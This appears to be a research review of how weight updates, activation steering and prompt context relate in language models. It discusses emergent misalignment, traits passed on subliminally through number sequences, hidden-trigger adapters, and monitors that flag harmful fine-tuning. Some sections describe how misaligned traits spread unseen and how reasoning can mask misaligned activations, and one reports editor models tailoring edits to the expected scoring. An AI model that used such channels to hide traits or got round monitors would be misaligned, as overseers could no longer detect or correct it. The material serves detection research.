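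Separate fine-tuning runs also seem to produce similar misalignment directions in models' activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found such similarities across independently fine-tuned models, and could change the models' behaviour by intervening along these directions. Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 between such directions, compared with 0.11 for a baseline.

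A shared direction may not represent misalignment, however. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a direction that separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy. Subtracting it from models fine-tuned on insecure code made them write code in reply to unrelated prompts much less often, but adding it to the original models had little effect. The direction may therefore indicate a particular kind of fine-tuning without being enough to cause the behaviour.

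### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A small example shows how training on one topic can affect others. Suppose a model's activations are (3, 1) on medical questions and (3, 0) on financial ones. The first number is large for any request for advice, and the second is nonzero only for medical questions. Fine-tuning has to raise the score for bad advice by 1 on medical questions.

If the update starts at zero, gradient descent moves it along (3, 1) until it reaches (0.3, 0.1), because 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. This update also raises the score for bad financial advice by 0.9. To leave financial questions unaffected, the update would have to be (0, 1), which is more than three times as long. The medical data does not favour this longer, narrower update.

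Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that language models also find the broad solution easier. They judged solutions by efficiency, meaning how far an update of a given norm lowers the training loss, and by stability, meaning how well the solution withstands small changes to the weights. The broad solution did better on both. This resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training favours the solution that needs smaller weights. (It doesn't conflict with the poor record of weight norm as a predictor, since that record comes from comparing different networks.)

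Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other topics at the same or a lower training loss. This fits the claim that broad solutions are easier to find, but all the runs may have ended near the same minimum.

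They also found that fine-tuning affected the answers to some questions much more than others. The model's activations on each question, recorded before fine-tuning, could alone explain 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The rest presumably depends partly on the training data, because different datasets affected the same questions differently.

### A character the model already had

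The toy example assumes that medical and financial advice share a direction. One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes one kind more prominent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for sparse-autoencoder latents that could make the original model misaligned. The most effective one activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions for such character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training.

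Nadaf tested this account by giving an unmodified model the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the responses were identical, any difference in activations over their tokens had to come from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated domains, including code, the subspaces containing the main differences had an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

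Removing the shared subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf added the persona signal to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

Applying the same projection to the weight gradient instead of the activations made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). Presumably the remaining weight changes could still produce the same activations, because blocking a direction in one layer's update doesn't prevent later layers from writing along it.

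This is strong evidence that the subspace matters in that model, but it doesn't fully explain why narrow training changes behaviour broadly. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training domain, so the subspace may be necessary for giving bad advice at all, not only for extending it to new topics. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* finds that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers resample their answers, whereas a model that had adopted one settled character should be more consistent.

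*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises a rival proposal that does not involve a persona. On this proposal, fine-tuning strengthens a target feature and, through superposition, other features whose directions overlap with it. Broad misalignment would then be a side effect of the kind of interference that makes individual weights hard to interpret.

The first training step does little to help us choose between these accounts. Nadaf measured how much that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code had a larger effect than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. On a measure that ignores step size, ordinary harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than insecure code did.

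*Follow the Gradient* (2026) also finds little connection between insecure-code examples and harmful outputs in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before fine-tuning. Its gradient-based score for linking the two was 0.552 before fine-tuning and 0.604 afterwards, where guessing gives 0.5. The original model's gradients therefore explain little about why training on insecure code leads to harmful answers elsewhere.

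### How close other behaviours are

A small update can have large effects if many different behaviours lie close to the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how close they are by adding random noise to every weight. For a score s, such as accuracy on mathematics problems, they define the density of improved solutions as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ is the pretrained weight vector, ε is Gaussian noise and m is the required improvement. If 30 of 1,000 noisy copies improve accuracy by at least five percentage points, the density for that margin is 3%.

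In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density of improved copies increased with model size. These copies were mostly specialised, so noise that helped with one task often made others worse, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Gan and Isola then tried thousands of random changes, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among the resulting models. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 79.8% to 87.1%, with no gradient steps.

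Part of the improvement came from formatting. In a separate breakdown with a strict answer checker, 19.0% of the test problems became correct only because the noisy models put the answer in the required format, while 12.3% went from a wrong answer to a right one. Better formatting is still a change in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that pretrained models are surrounded by specialists in reasoning.

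Varied pretraining seems to be important. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, then randomly changed the weights to look for nearby networks that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, the random changes hardly altered the predictions. After pretraining on many shapes, the changes produced many different continuations, some close to the line. After pretraining only on lines, the network already continued them almost perfectly, and random changes couldn't improve it.

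*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, drawing 300 noisy copies at each noise level and scoring 20 of them again. On average, a fifth of these qualified as mathematics experts. Adapters trained on the experts' answers kept 48% of the experts' improvement, compared with 92% when the answers came from adapters that had learned by ordinary training. Random search can therefore find useful changes, but they seem harder to transfer in this way than changes found by training.

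### Traits passed on through numbers

A model can learn a trait from fine-tuning data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to choose the teacher's. The effect was strong when the teacher and student started from the same model, but the researchers found no transfer between independently initialised models.

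A theorem explains why shared starting weights help. Let both models start at θ₀, and let the teacher take a small gradient step on a loss L_T that rewards the trait:

Δθ_T = −η_T ∇L_T(θ₀)

The student then trains on any input x to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output on x with respect to the weights. For small steps, the two outputs differ by about JΔθ_T, so with half the squared error as the loss, the student's step is

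Δθ_S ≈ η_S Jᵀ J Δθ_T

Taking the dot product with the teacher's step gives

Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≈ η_S ‖JΔθ_T‖² ≥ 0

Training the student to imitate the teacher on any input moves the student's weights partly in the direction the teacher's weights moved, unless the teacher's update has no effect on its output on that input. Since the teacher moved against the gradient of L_T, the student's step also lowers L_T or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation.

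The single neuron from the start of this report shows the effect. Training on (1, 2) with a target of 3 moved its weights from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.4). This trained neuron is the teacher, and a student neuron starts with the original weights, (1, 0). On the unrelated input (1, 0), the teacher outputs 1.2 and the student outputs 1. One step of training the student to match the teacher on this input, with a learning rate of 0.5, moves the student's weights to (1.1, 0). Its output on (1, 2) rises from 1 to 1.1, closer to the target of 3, although it was never trained on that example.

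A student that starts at (0, 3) and trains on the same example moves to (0.6, 3). Its output on (1, 2) rises from 6 to 6.6, further from the target. Both students received the same input and label, so the content of the data can't explain why only one of them moved towards the teacher's target.

The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) provides evidence that the alignment can persist and contribute to the transfer, based on networks trained on handwritten digits.

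More recent experiments show that shared starting weights help but are not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small Pythia models on animal preferences. They counted how often a student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase in the animal's probability among those students, compared with their matched controls.

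| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A model can evidently also pick up a preference from how often each number appears, even though the numbers don't refer to animals. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5–36% remained in another model family.

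### How a student stores the trait

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that instructing the teacher model to love an animal affects it much like adding a fixed vector to its activations. Fine-tuning gave the student model a similar vector. Restoring the original model's activations along that direction removed over half of the student's preference. Traits also transferred better when their vectors steered the original model more effectively (correlation 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B), so researchers could predict which preferences a student would acquire.

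Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, showed that a trait learned in fine-tuning can depend heavily on the adapter's rank and the system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 20.8% with a rank-8 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning had no such effect. Removing the system prompt used in training lowered the rank-32 rate to 12.9%.

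That prompt included the name "Qwen". For cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the positions of this name recovered most of the effect, and switching it on everywhere else recovered very little. Nief and colleagues also copied the resulting activations into a model without the adapter. This worked at many earlier positions but not at the last token before the answer, which suggests that attention has to process the signal first. The update stores the trait, but whether the trait affects the answer depends on the prompt and on how attention moves information through the prompt.

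The title of Blank and colleagues' paper is too strong, however. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences in a small Pythia model by training all its weights with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce the effect.

### What did this update teach?

When fine-tuning changes a model in unexpected ways, the developer may want to know what the model learned. The training data can be a poor guide, as the number sequences show. Researchers have tried to find out from the model's activations, weights and outputs.

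The activation difference lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages the change over 10,000 unrelated texts:

δⱼ = E[h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ]

where h is the residual-stream vector at position j in a middle layer. An AI agent received words related to the differences at the first five positions, along with text that the model wrote when steered by them. It then guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5.

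When the agent had the activation differences and could ask five questions, it identified at least the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Without the differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It scored 4 or more for 30% of the models with the differences and 1% without them. It also found, without asking any questions, that a model trained only on number sequences had learned a preference for cats.

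These scores may exaggerate how well the method would work on ordinary fine-tuning. When all the training examples concern the same subject, a model can lower its loss by adding the same signal to every input. The researchers tested this by replacing the activations along δ with those of the original model. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose, while loss on ordinary text fell in two of three models, as expected if the signal were a form of overfitting.

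Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly weakened the signal. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Mixing in ordinary text also sometimes made the models learn the intended facts less well, but broad chat training left little or no trace even without it. The method therefore works best at finding a lesson that every training example repeats.

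Several extensions try to get more information from the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies it by the original model's derivatives to estimate its effect on the final layer, much as the derivative identified the direction that mattered in the x² example. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates differences into sentences. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original does, which doesn't require internal activations.

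In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe its own update. They made 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which gave the model a fondness for some topic, which it showed only after a secret code. Then they trained one further adapter on 4,660 of these. With this adapter attached, a fine-tuned model learned to answer correctly when asked what topic it had been trained on.

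On the 100 remaining updates, the describing adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B. When another language model predicted the topic from the fine-tuned model's replies to 20 ordinary questions, its answers scored 1.38. The adapter also scored over 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, although all its training examples had used codes as triggers.

An adapter trained on hidden topics did not generalise to other kinds of update. It scored 1.25 at summarising what models had learned from news stories, while one trained on news scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the secret code, but it failed on all 100 test updates for each of five models. Similarly, Astra had detected a poisoned model without finding its keyword. Triggers like these may be harder to recover because the model only has to recognise them, not produce them.

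The describing adapter works while the fine-tuned model is running, so this isn't purely a weight-reading method. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter relies mainly on the weights or on the activations they produce. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a more direct weight-based method, which compares a student's LoRA update with directions for words in the original model.

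### Forecasting a change of character

All these methods examine a model after fine-tuning. Persona vectors can also give a warning beforehand. A persona vector v is the average difference between a model's activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that don't, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, also used these vectors to screen training data. For each prompt, they compared the activations on the dataset's response, a(y), with those on the model's own response, a(y′):

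forecast = E[(a(y) − a(y′)) · v] / ‖v‖

If the dataset's responses average 5 along the direction for sycophancy and the model's own responses average 2, the forecast is the difference, 3, and training should make the model more sycophantic. Calculating the forecast requires only the original model's activations, but someone has to think of the trait first. The forecast also leaves out the learning rate, the rank of the adapter and everything else that determines how far training moves the weights.

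*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven trait directions during training. Kaplan reports that this method distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three kinds of data that hadn't been used to build it. However, it needs frequent checkpoints and careful calibration, and it doesn't identify the cause of a change.

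Kaplan used this monitor to compare models' answers with their activations. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were trained on medical advice, with the harmful share ranging from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, Llama's activations and answers shifted together. Qwen's activations also shifted steadily, but when it reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%.

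With reasoning switched off, answers from the same weights worsened steadily, closely tracking the activations. The activations had therefore shown a change that would appear under a different setting. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so Qwen wasn't simply reasoning harmfully and then giving harmless answers. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text also seemed to hide some of the change, roughly half as much as real reasoning did, although Kaplan is less certain of that estimate.

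## When can a weight update, a change in activations and attention to context stand in for one another?

A student model that learns a trait from a teacher's number sequences can behave much as if someone had added a fixed vector to its activations. Examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers about as much as fine-tuning on the same examples. But many of the equivalences between changes to weights, activations and context hold only for one input or one kind of input. They can fail on new inputs, so it can matter which kind of change researchers study.

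### A rank-one update is a form of steering

If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adding the rank-one update ΔW = uvᵀ changes the output to

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

The update adds the vector u scaled by v·h, so its strength depends on the input h, whereas an ordinary steering vector has the same strength for every input. If v = (0.5, 0), the update adds 2u on the input (4, 1) and nothing on (0, 3).

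A fixed vector is a good substitute for the update when v·h hardly varies. If h̄ is the average input, then

(v·h)u = (v·h̄)u + (v·(h − h̄))u

The first term is a fixed steering vector, and the second is the part of the update's effect that this vector leaves out. If v·h always lies between 1.9 and 2.1, adding 2u instead closely approximates the update. If v·h is 2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half, the average is zero, so the fixed vector has no effect, even though the update may have a large one.

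Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, apply the same idea to whole networks. They multiply each LoRA update by a strength sₖ and approximate the activations at a later layer by

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + Σₖ sₖ ∂h/∂sₖ

with the derivatives evaluated at s = 0. Averaging each derivative over a sample of prompts gives one steering vector per adapter. They prove that the error is small if the activations change almost linearly as the strengths grow and the derivatives vary little between inputs. In their tests, these vectors controlled single behaviours and combinations of behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods did.

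Fine-tuned models sometimes generalise in surprising ways, acting on the consequences of facts scattered through their training data. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that in many such cases, LoRA had essentially added a constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept.

Weight changes can also do more than a fixed vector added to the activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then steering the model with the difference between the two weight changes. This often generalises further than activation steering, possibly because the effect of a weight change on the activations can vary with the input.

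### An edit that stops thinking loops

The best-documented example of steering through weights is an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reasons at length before answering. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen's mathematics without using gradients. Astra could inspect and change the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of text. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, 93% of Qwen's answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, because the model tended to repeat the same few lines until it was cut off.

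*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It ran Qwen on them, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each kind of text, and subtracted one average from the other. The loop direction u is this difference scaled to length one.

Astra then edited the output matrices of the multilayer perceptrons in layers 15 and 19. Such a matrix multiplies each of its columns wⱼ by a hidden activation hⱼ and adds up the results, so u·wⱼ measures how strongly column j pushes the model towards looping. Astra replaced wⱼ with

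wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

Setting α = 1 removes an edited column's component along u, while setting α = 6 changes a component of 1 to −5. Every edited column changes by a multiple of u, so the edit to a layer is ΔW = uvᵀ, where vⱼ is −α(u·wⱼ) for edited columns and zero for the rest.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
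| Every column, random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The result for the random direction shows that disturbing these layers isn't enough. The final edit changed 64 columns per layer, or 0.016% of the model's weights. It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that reached the token limit to 33%. Barry points out that the edit helps wherever the model loops, and a score for following instructions rose from 21.0% to 62.3% even though the practice problems were all mathematical.

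The attempt took 20.3 hours, including a long service outage, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. Astra needed only 15 minutes to find u, but about 8 hours to choose v. Barry recognised the choice of v as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

minimise Σⱼ |vⱼ|

subject to v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε on productive ones

The first condition makes the edit push looping tokens away from u by at least δ, and the second keeps it from disturbing normal reasoning. No v meets all the conditions in practice, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to zero. The solution took about a minute to compute and needed only 8 columns per layer. It scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. Barry also reports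 that a steering vector has the same effect.

*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also classifies Astra's edit as activation steering, and improves on it by training v while keeping u fixed. The paper reports that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's own answers. But Barry's program still reached 47.8% with a direction taken from Qwen's answers, so a well-chosen v seems to make up for much of the difference.

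### Other edits with similar effects

A small change other than Astra's edit also stops the loops. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task, and Claude raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing how the model chooses tokens. Claude rescaled the last normalisation step, which makes the choice of each token more random, and adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning. Rescaling alone raised accuracy to 21–22% and gave nearly all of the improvement in following instructions.

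In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to find a third kind of edit. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, Qwen's accuracy was 15.4%. Fine-tuning only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients raised it to 39.0–45.5%. Changing 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%.

These large gradients were concentrated on one nearly constant channel, or entry of the activation vector, in each of the first three layers. If a channel is always about 5, changing the weights that multiply it by (0.02, −0.01) adds about (0.1, −0.05) to their output at every token. The edit therefore acts as a steering vector of almost fixed strength. Networks often use bias terms to add such constants, but Qwen has none. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of editing only the weights that multiply these channels.

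Syed's and Astra's edits both reduce looping, but which performs better depends on the token limit, so a comparison at one limit would have missed much of the difference. With 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit reached 39.5% and Astra's only 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's reached 52.1% and Syed's about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's at half strength gave 62.2%.

### Did the edit add ability?

Maier points out that Takehi and colleagues themselves say Astra's edit removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. Astra raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier also notes that Astra had only one attempt at each budget and that more test runs didn't always help. With 25 batches instead of 50, Qwen's MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%.

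In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) tested the claim directly by switching off Qwen's reasoning mode without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the unedited model scored 7.6% on MATH-500 and the edited model scored 51.7%. Switching reasoning off raised the unedited model's score to 48.6%, recovering 93% of the gain from editing. It recovered 82% of the gain on a set of school mathematics problems and 56% on harder multiple-choice questions.

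Two models with equal accuracy may still be able to solve different problems. Yang and colleagues therefore took the problems on which Qwen had looped in all four attempts, and collected 32 more answers to each from the unedited model under eight changes to how it generates text. Some of these changes stopped the reasoning early and made the model answer. On MATH-500, 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers were to problems that the unedited model had solved at least once in these extra attempts.

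That figure alone is weak evidence, because it was about as high for copies of Qwen trained on a larger model's correct solutions, and those copies may well have learned something new. So the researchers also counted how many of the remaining problems each model could solve with the same number of finished answers. The edited model solved 21 fewer than the unedited model with reasoning switched off on MATH-500, and 18 fewer on the school problems. The trained copies solved 13 more on the school problems, so the test can detect added ability there. On MATH-500 they did no better than the unedited model, so the test might miss a small gain in ability.

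Individual answers were correct 3.1 to 9.3 percentage points more often with the edit than with the best change to text generation. On MATH-500, however, voting among several answers with reasoning switched off gave better results without using more tokens.

### Training as attention to past examples

Weight updates also have an exact equivalent in a simple form of attention. After plain gradient descent, a layer's weights are W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ, where each xₜ is a training input and eₜ is its error signal multiplied by minus the learning rate. Training has therefore changed the layer's output on a new input x′ by

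Σₜ eₜ(xₜ·x′)

Here x′ acts as a query, the training inputs as keys and the scaled error signals as values. Irie and colleagues call this unnormalised attention because the weights are plain dot products rather than softmax outputs, so they can be negative and needn't sum to one.

In the earlier single-neuron example, the training input was (1, 2) and the scaled error signal was 0.2. Attending to this one example adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the output on (2, 1) and nothing to the output on (2, −1).

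Irie and colleagues point out that a network in this form never forgets a training example, since each one keeps its own term in the sum. The network can still lose a skill if the terms from later examples cancel the earlier ones. They also note that the same matrix can be decomposed into keys and values in many ways. We therefore can't tell from the finished weights which examples produced them, even though the weights determine every output of the layer.

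In 2021, Schlag and colleagues used the same identity in the opposite direction, to interpret transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax:

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query. The model builds it up as it reads the prompt, with each token adding a rank-one term, and then applies it like any other weight matrix. Researchers call such temporary weights fast weights. For example, two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 3 and 5 produce the fast weights (3, 5), and applying these to the query (0, 1) gives 5.

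Ordinary attention is harder to reduce to fast weights. The softmax makes the output a nonlinear function of the query, so in general no single matrix of this kind gives the right result for every query.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

If attention can act like a weight update, a model might learn from examples in its prompt by carrying out something like a training step. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a linear attention layer can do this for linear regression. Suppose the prompt contains inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, and a linear model starts with all its weights at zero. Its error signal on example i is −yᵢ, so one gradient step on the summed loss gives it the weights η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Its prediction for x′ is then

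η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x′)

A linear attention head with keys xᵢ, values ηyᵢ and query x′ makes the same prediction as a linear model that starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, on half the summed squared error over the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). With one example, x = (1, 2) and y = 3, and a learning rate of 0.1, both predict 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 1.2 for the input (2, 1), where 4 is the dot product of the two inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small linear-attention models trained on linear regression problems behaved much like this construction.

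It is doubtful that ordinary language models do the same. They use softmax attention, and the tasks people give them are rarely linear regression. In the formula, reversing the sign of every label yᵢ reverses the prediction, but in 2022 Min and colleagues found that much of the benefit of examples comes from showing the model the format and the possible labels. The order of the examples also often affects a language model's answers, but it doesn't change the sum.

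Even matching predictions wouldn't show which procedure a model uses, because different procedures can make similar predictions. Some researchers have proposed that models carry out ridge regression, and others attribute in-context learning to induction heads, which copy from the prompt instead of fitting anything to it.

### Context as a rank-one update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove an equivalence that doesn't require linear attention or any particular task. Consider one position in a transformer. Let a be the attention layer's output there without the context, a_C its output with the context, and W the first matrix of the multilayer perceptron that follows. The context then has the same effect on that matrix's output as the update

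ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is the same weight shift as in the activity-weight duality, except that it accounts for added context instead of the difference between a training and a test example.

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the context's contribution past the multilayer perceptron. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) includes a change to the last layer's biases as well as the rank-one update. It also extends the analysis to other positions and blocks, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

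The equivalence is exact but applies to one query at a time, because a and a_C depend on the query. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 2), and on one query the context changes the attention output from (3, 4) to (4, 4). The equivalent weight change is (0.12, 0.16). On a second query, the context changes the attention output from (4, −3) to (5, −3), which raises the neuron's output from −2 to −1. With the updated weights and no context, the neuron's output on the second query is still 4.48 − 6.48 = −2, not the −1 that the context produces.

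Any context thus has an equivalent weight update for each question, but the same update may not work for every question. A theory of this kind can describe what the context did on a question once someone has run the model on both. To predict the model's answers to new questions, it would also have to specify how the update changes from one question to the next. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on the result to explain why steering vectors and direct weight updates can control a model as a prompt does.

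### Writing a prompt into the weights

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested how well permanent weight changes can replace examples in a prompt. They used six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Frontier language models received 16 examples of a task and edited Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights so that it could do the task without examples in its prompt. The frontier models could run Qwen 50 times but couldn't use gradients.

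The editors usually rediscovered a known representation of a task, the task vector, which is the shift that the examples cause in the residual stream at the prompt's last token. They measured this vector and wrote it into the weights. The sparsest edits used a few nearly inactive units in the multilayer perceptrons. The edited input weights of each unit detected the prompt's format, and its output weights added the task vector when the unit fired, so the edit amounted to activation steering applied only to prompts in that format.

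With the original wording, the edits worked as well as the examples. With a question-and-answer wording that the editors hadn't seen, most of the effect disappeared:

| Method | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89% | 89% |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 13% |
| Rank-one fine-tuning on the examples | 88% | 48% |

The switch explains the failure because it responds to the format rather than the task. The editors had also optimised what they expected the researchers to score. When they could see four wordings and knew that the test would cover them, average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%. However, accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the edits were far larger, typically changing several million weights.

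Some of the editors' success came from what they already knew. Many added examples of their own, and when limited to the 16 they had received, their accuracy fell to about 80–86%, compared with 86–88% for fine-tuning. Skianis and Likas also tried a single rank-one update based on Dherin and colleagues' formula. Its accuracy averaged only 13%, with 59% on capitals and 0% on translation and arithmetic. They tuned only its layer and scale, so a better version may exist, but we would expect a low score if different questions need different updates.

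A model can also generalise differently from the same facts depending on whether it is fine-tuned on them or given them in context. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues either fine-tuned a model on invented facts that it couldn't have seen in pretraining or put those facts in its prompt. They then asked questions that required reversing a relation or combining several facts. The model generally made these inferences more flexibly when the facts were in its prompt. Adding inferences drawn in context to the training data improved generalisation from fine-tuning.

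The dual form suggests one reason for the difference. Suppose a model trains on "Ada's teacher is Bo". When it learns to predict "Bo", the layer's inputs xₜ come from the words about Ada, and the error signals eₜ raise the score of "Bo". A question that mentions only Bo may give an input x′ that overlaps little with xₜ, so eₜ(xₜ·x′) is small and the update hardly affects the answer. If the sentence is in the prompt, an attention head can attend from "Bo" in the question to "Bo" in the sentence, where the residual stream may already contain information about Ada, so the model can use the fact whether the question names Ada or Bo.

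### Interventions that miss the mechanism

An intervention can produce the right output without revealing how the model normally produces it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen with patching, which swaps activations between two prompts. Huang and colleagues used this kind of swap to test directions.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts, so the model must distinguish them some other way. Patching either entry alone from A into B has no effect. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives B's activation the same component along that direction as A's, which moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes because the patch turns a difference in the unread first entry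 into a change in the second, which was inactive on both prompts.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the next word should be "Mary". They searched one multilayer perceptron layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Patching along the best direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, yet patching the layer's entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, patching along the rest cut the preference by 13.5%.

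A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it cut the model's preference by 140.7%, leaving a weaker preference the other way, and the direction kept most of its effect after the corresponding removal. The researchers also had independent evidence about which attention heads use the order of the names. They conclude that patching can find real mechanisms, but that a change in the output alone doesn't confirm one.

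The problem extends to weights, because every patch along a single direction has an equivalent rank-one edit. For example, an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can use a v that responds to the Eiffel Tower and a u that promotes "Rome". The edit can be made in any layer with a suitable route to the output, even if the model stores the tower's location elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and Makelov and colleagues' later analysis offers an explanation. Edited models also often fail to draw the obvious consequences of a changed fact, as one would expect if the edit bypassed the mechanism that normally uses that fact.

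Astra's control showed that Qwen's loop direction has more effect than a random one, but edits to the first three layers and to the output also reduced looping. The success of Astra's edit therefore doesn't show that the loops begin in the 128 columns it changed, or that other models' loops would respond to the same edit.
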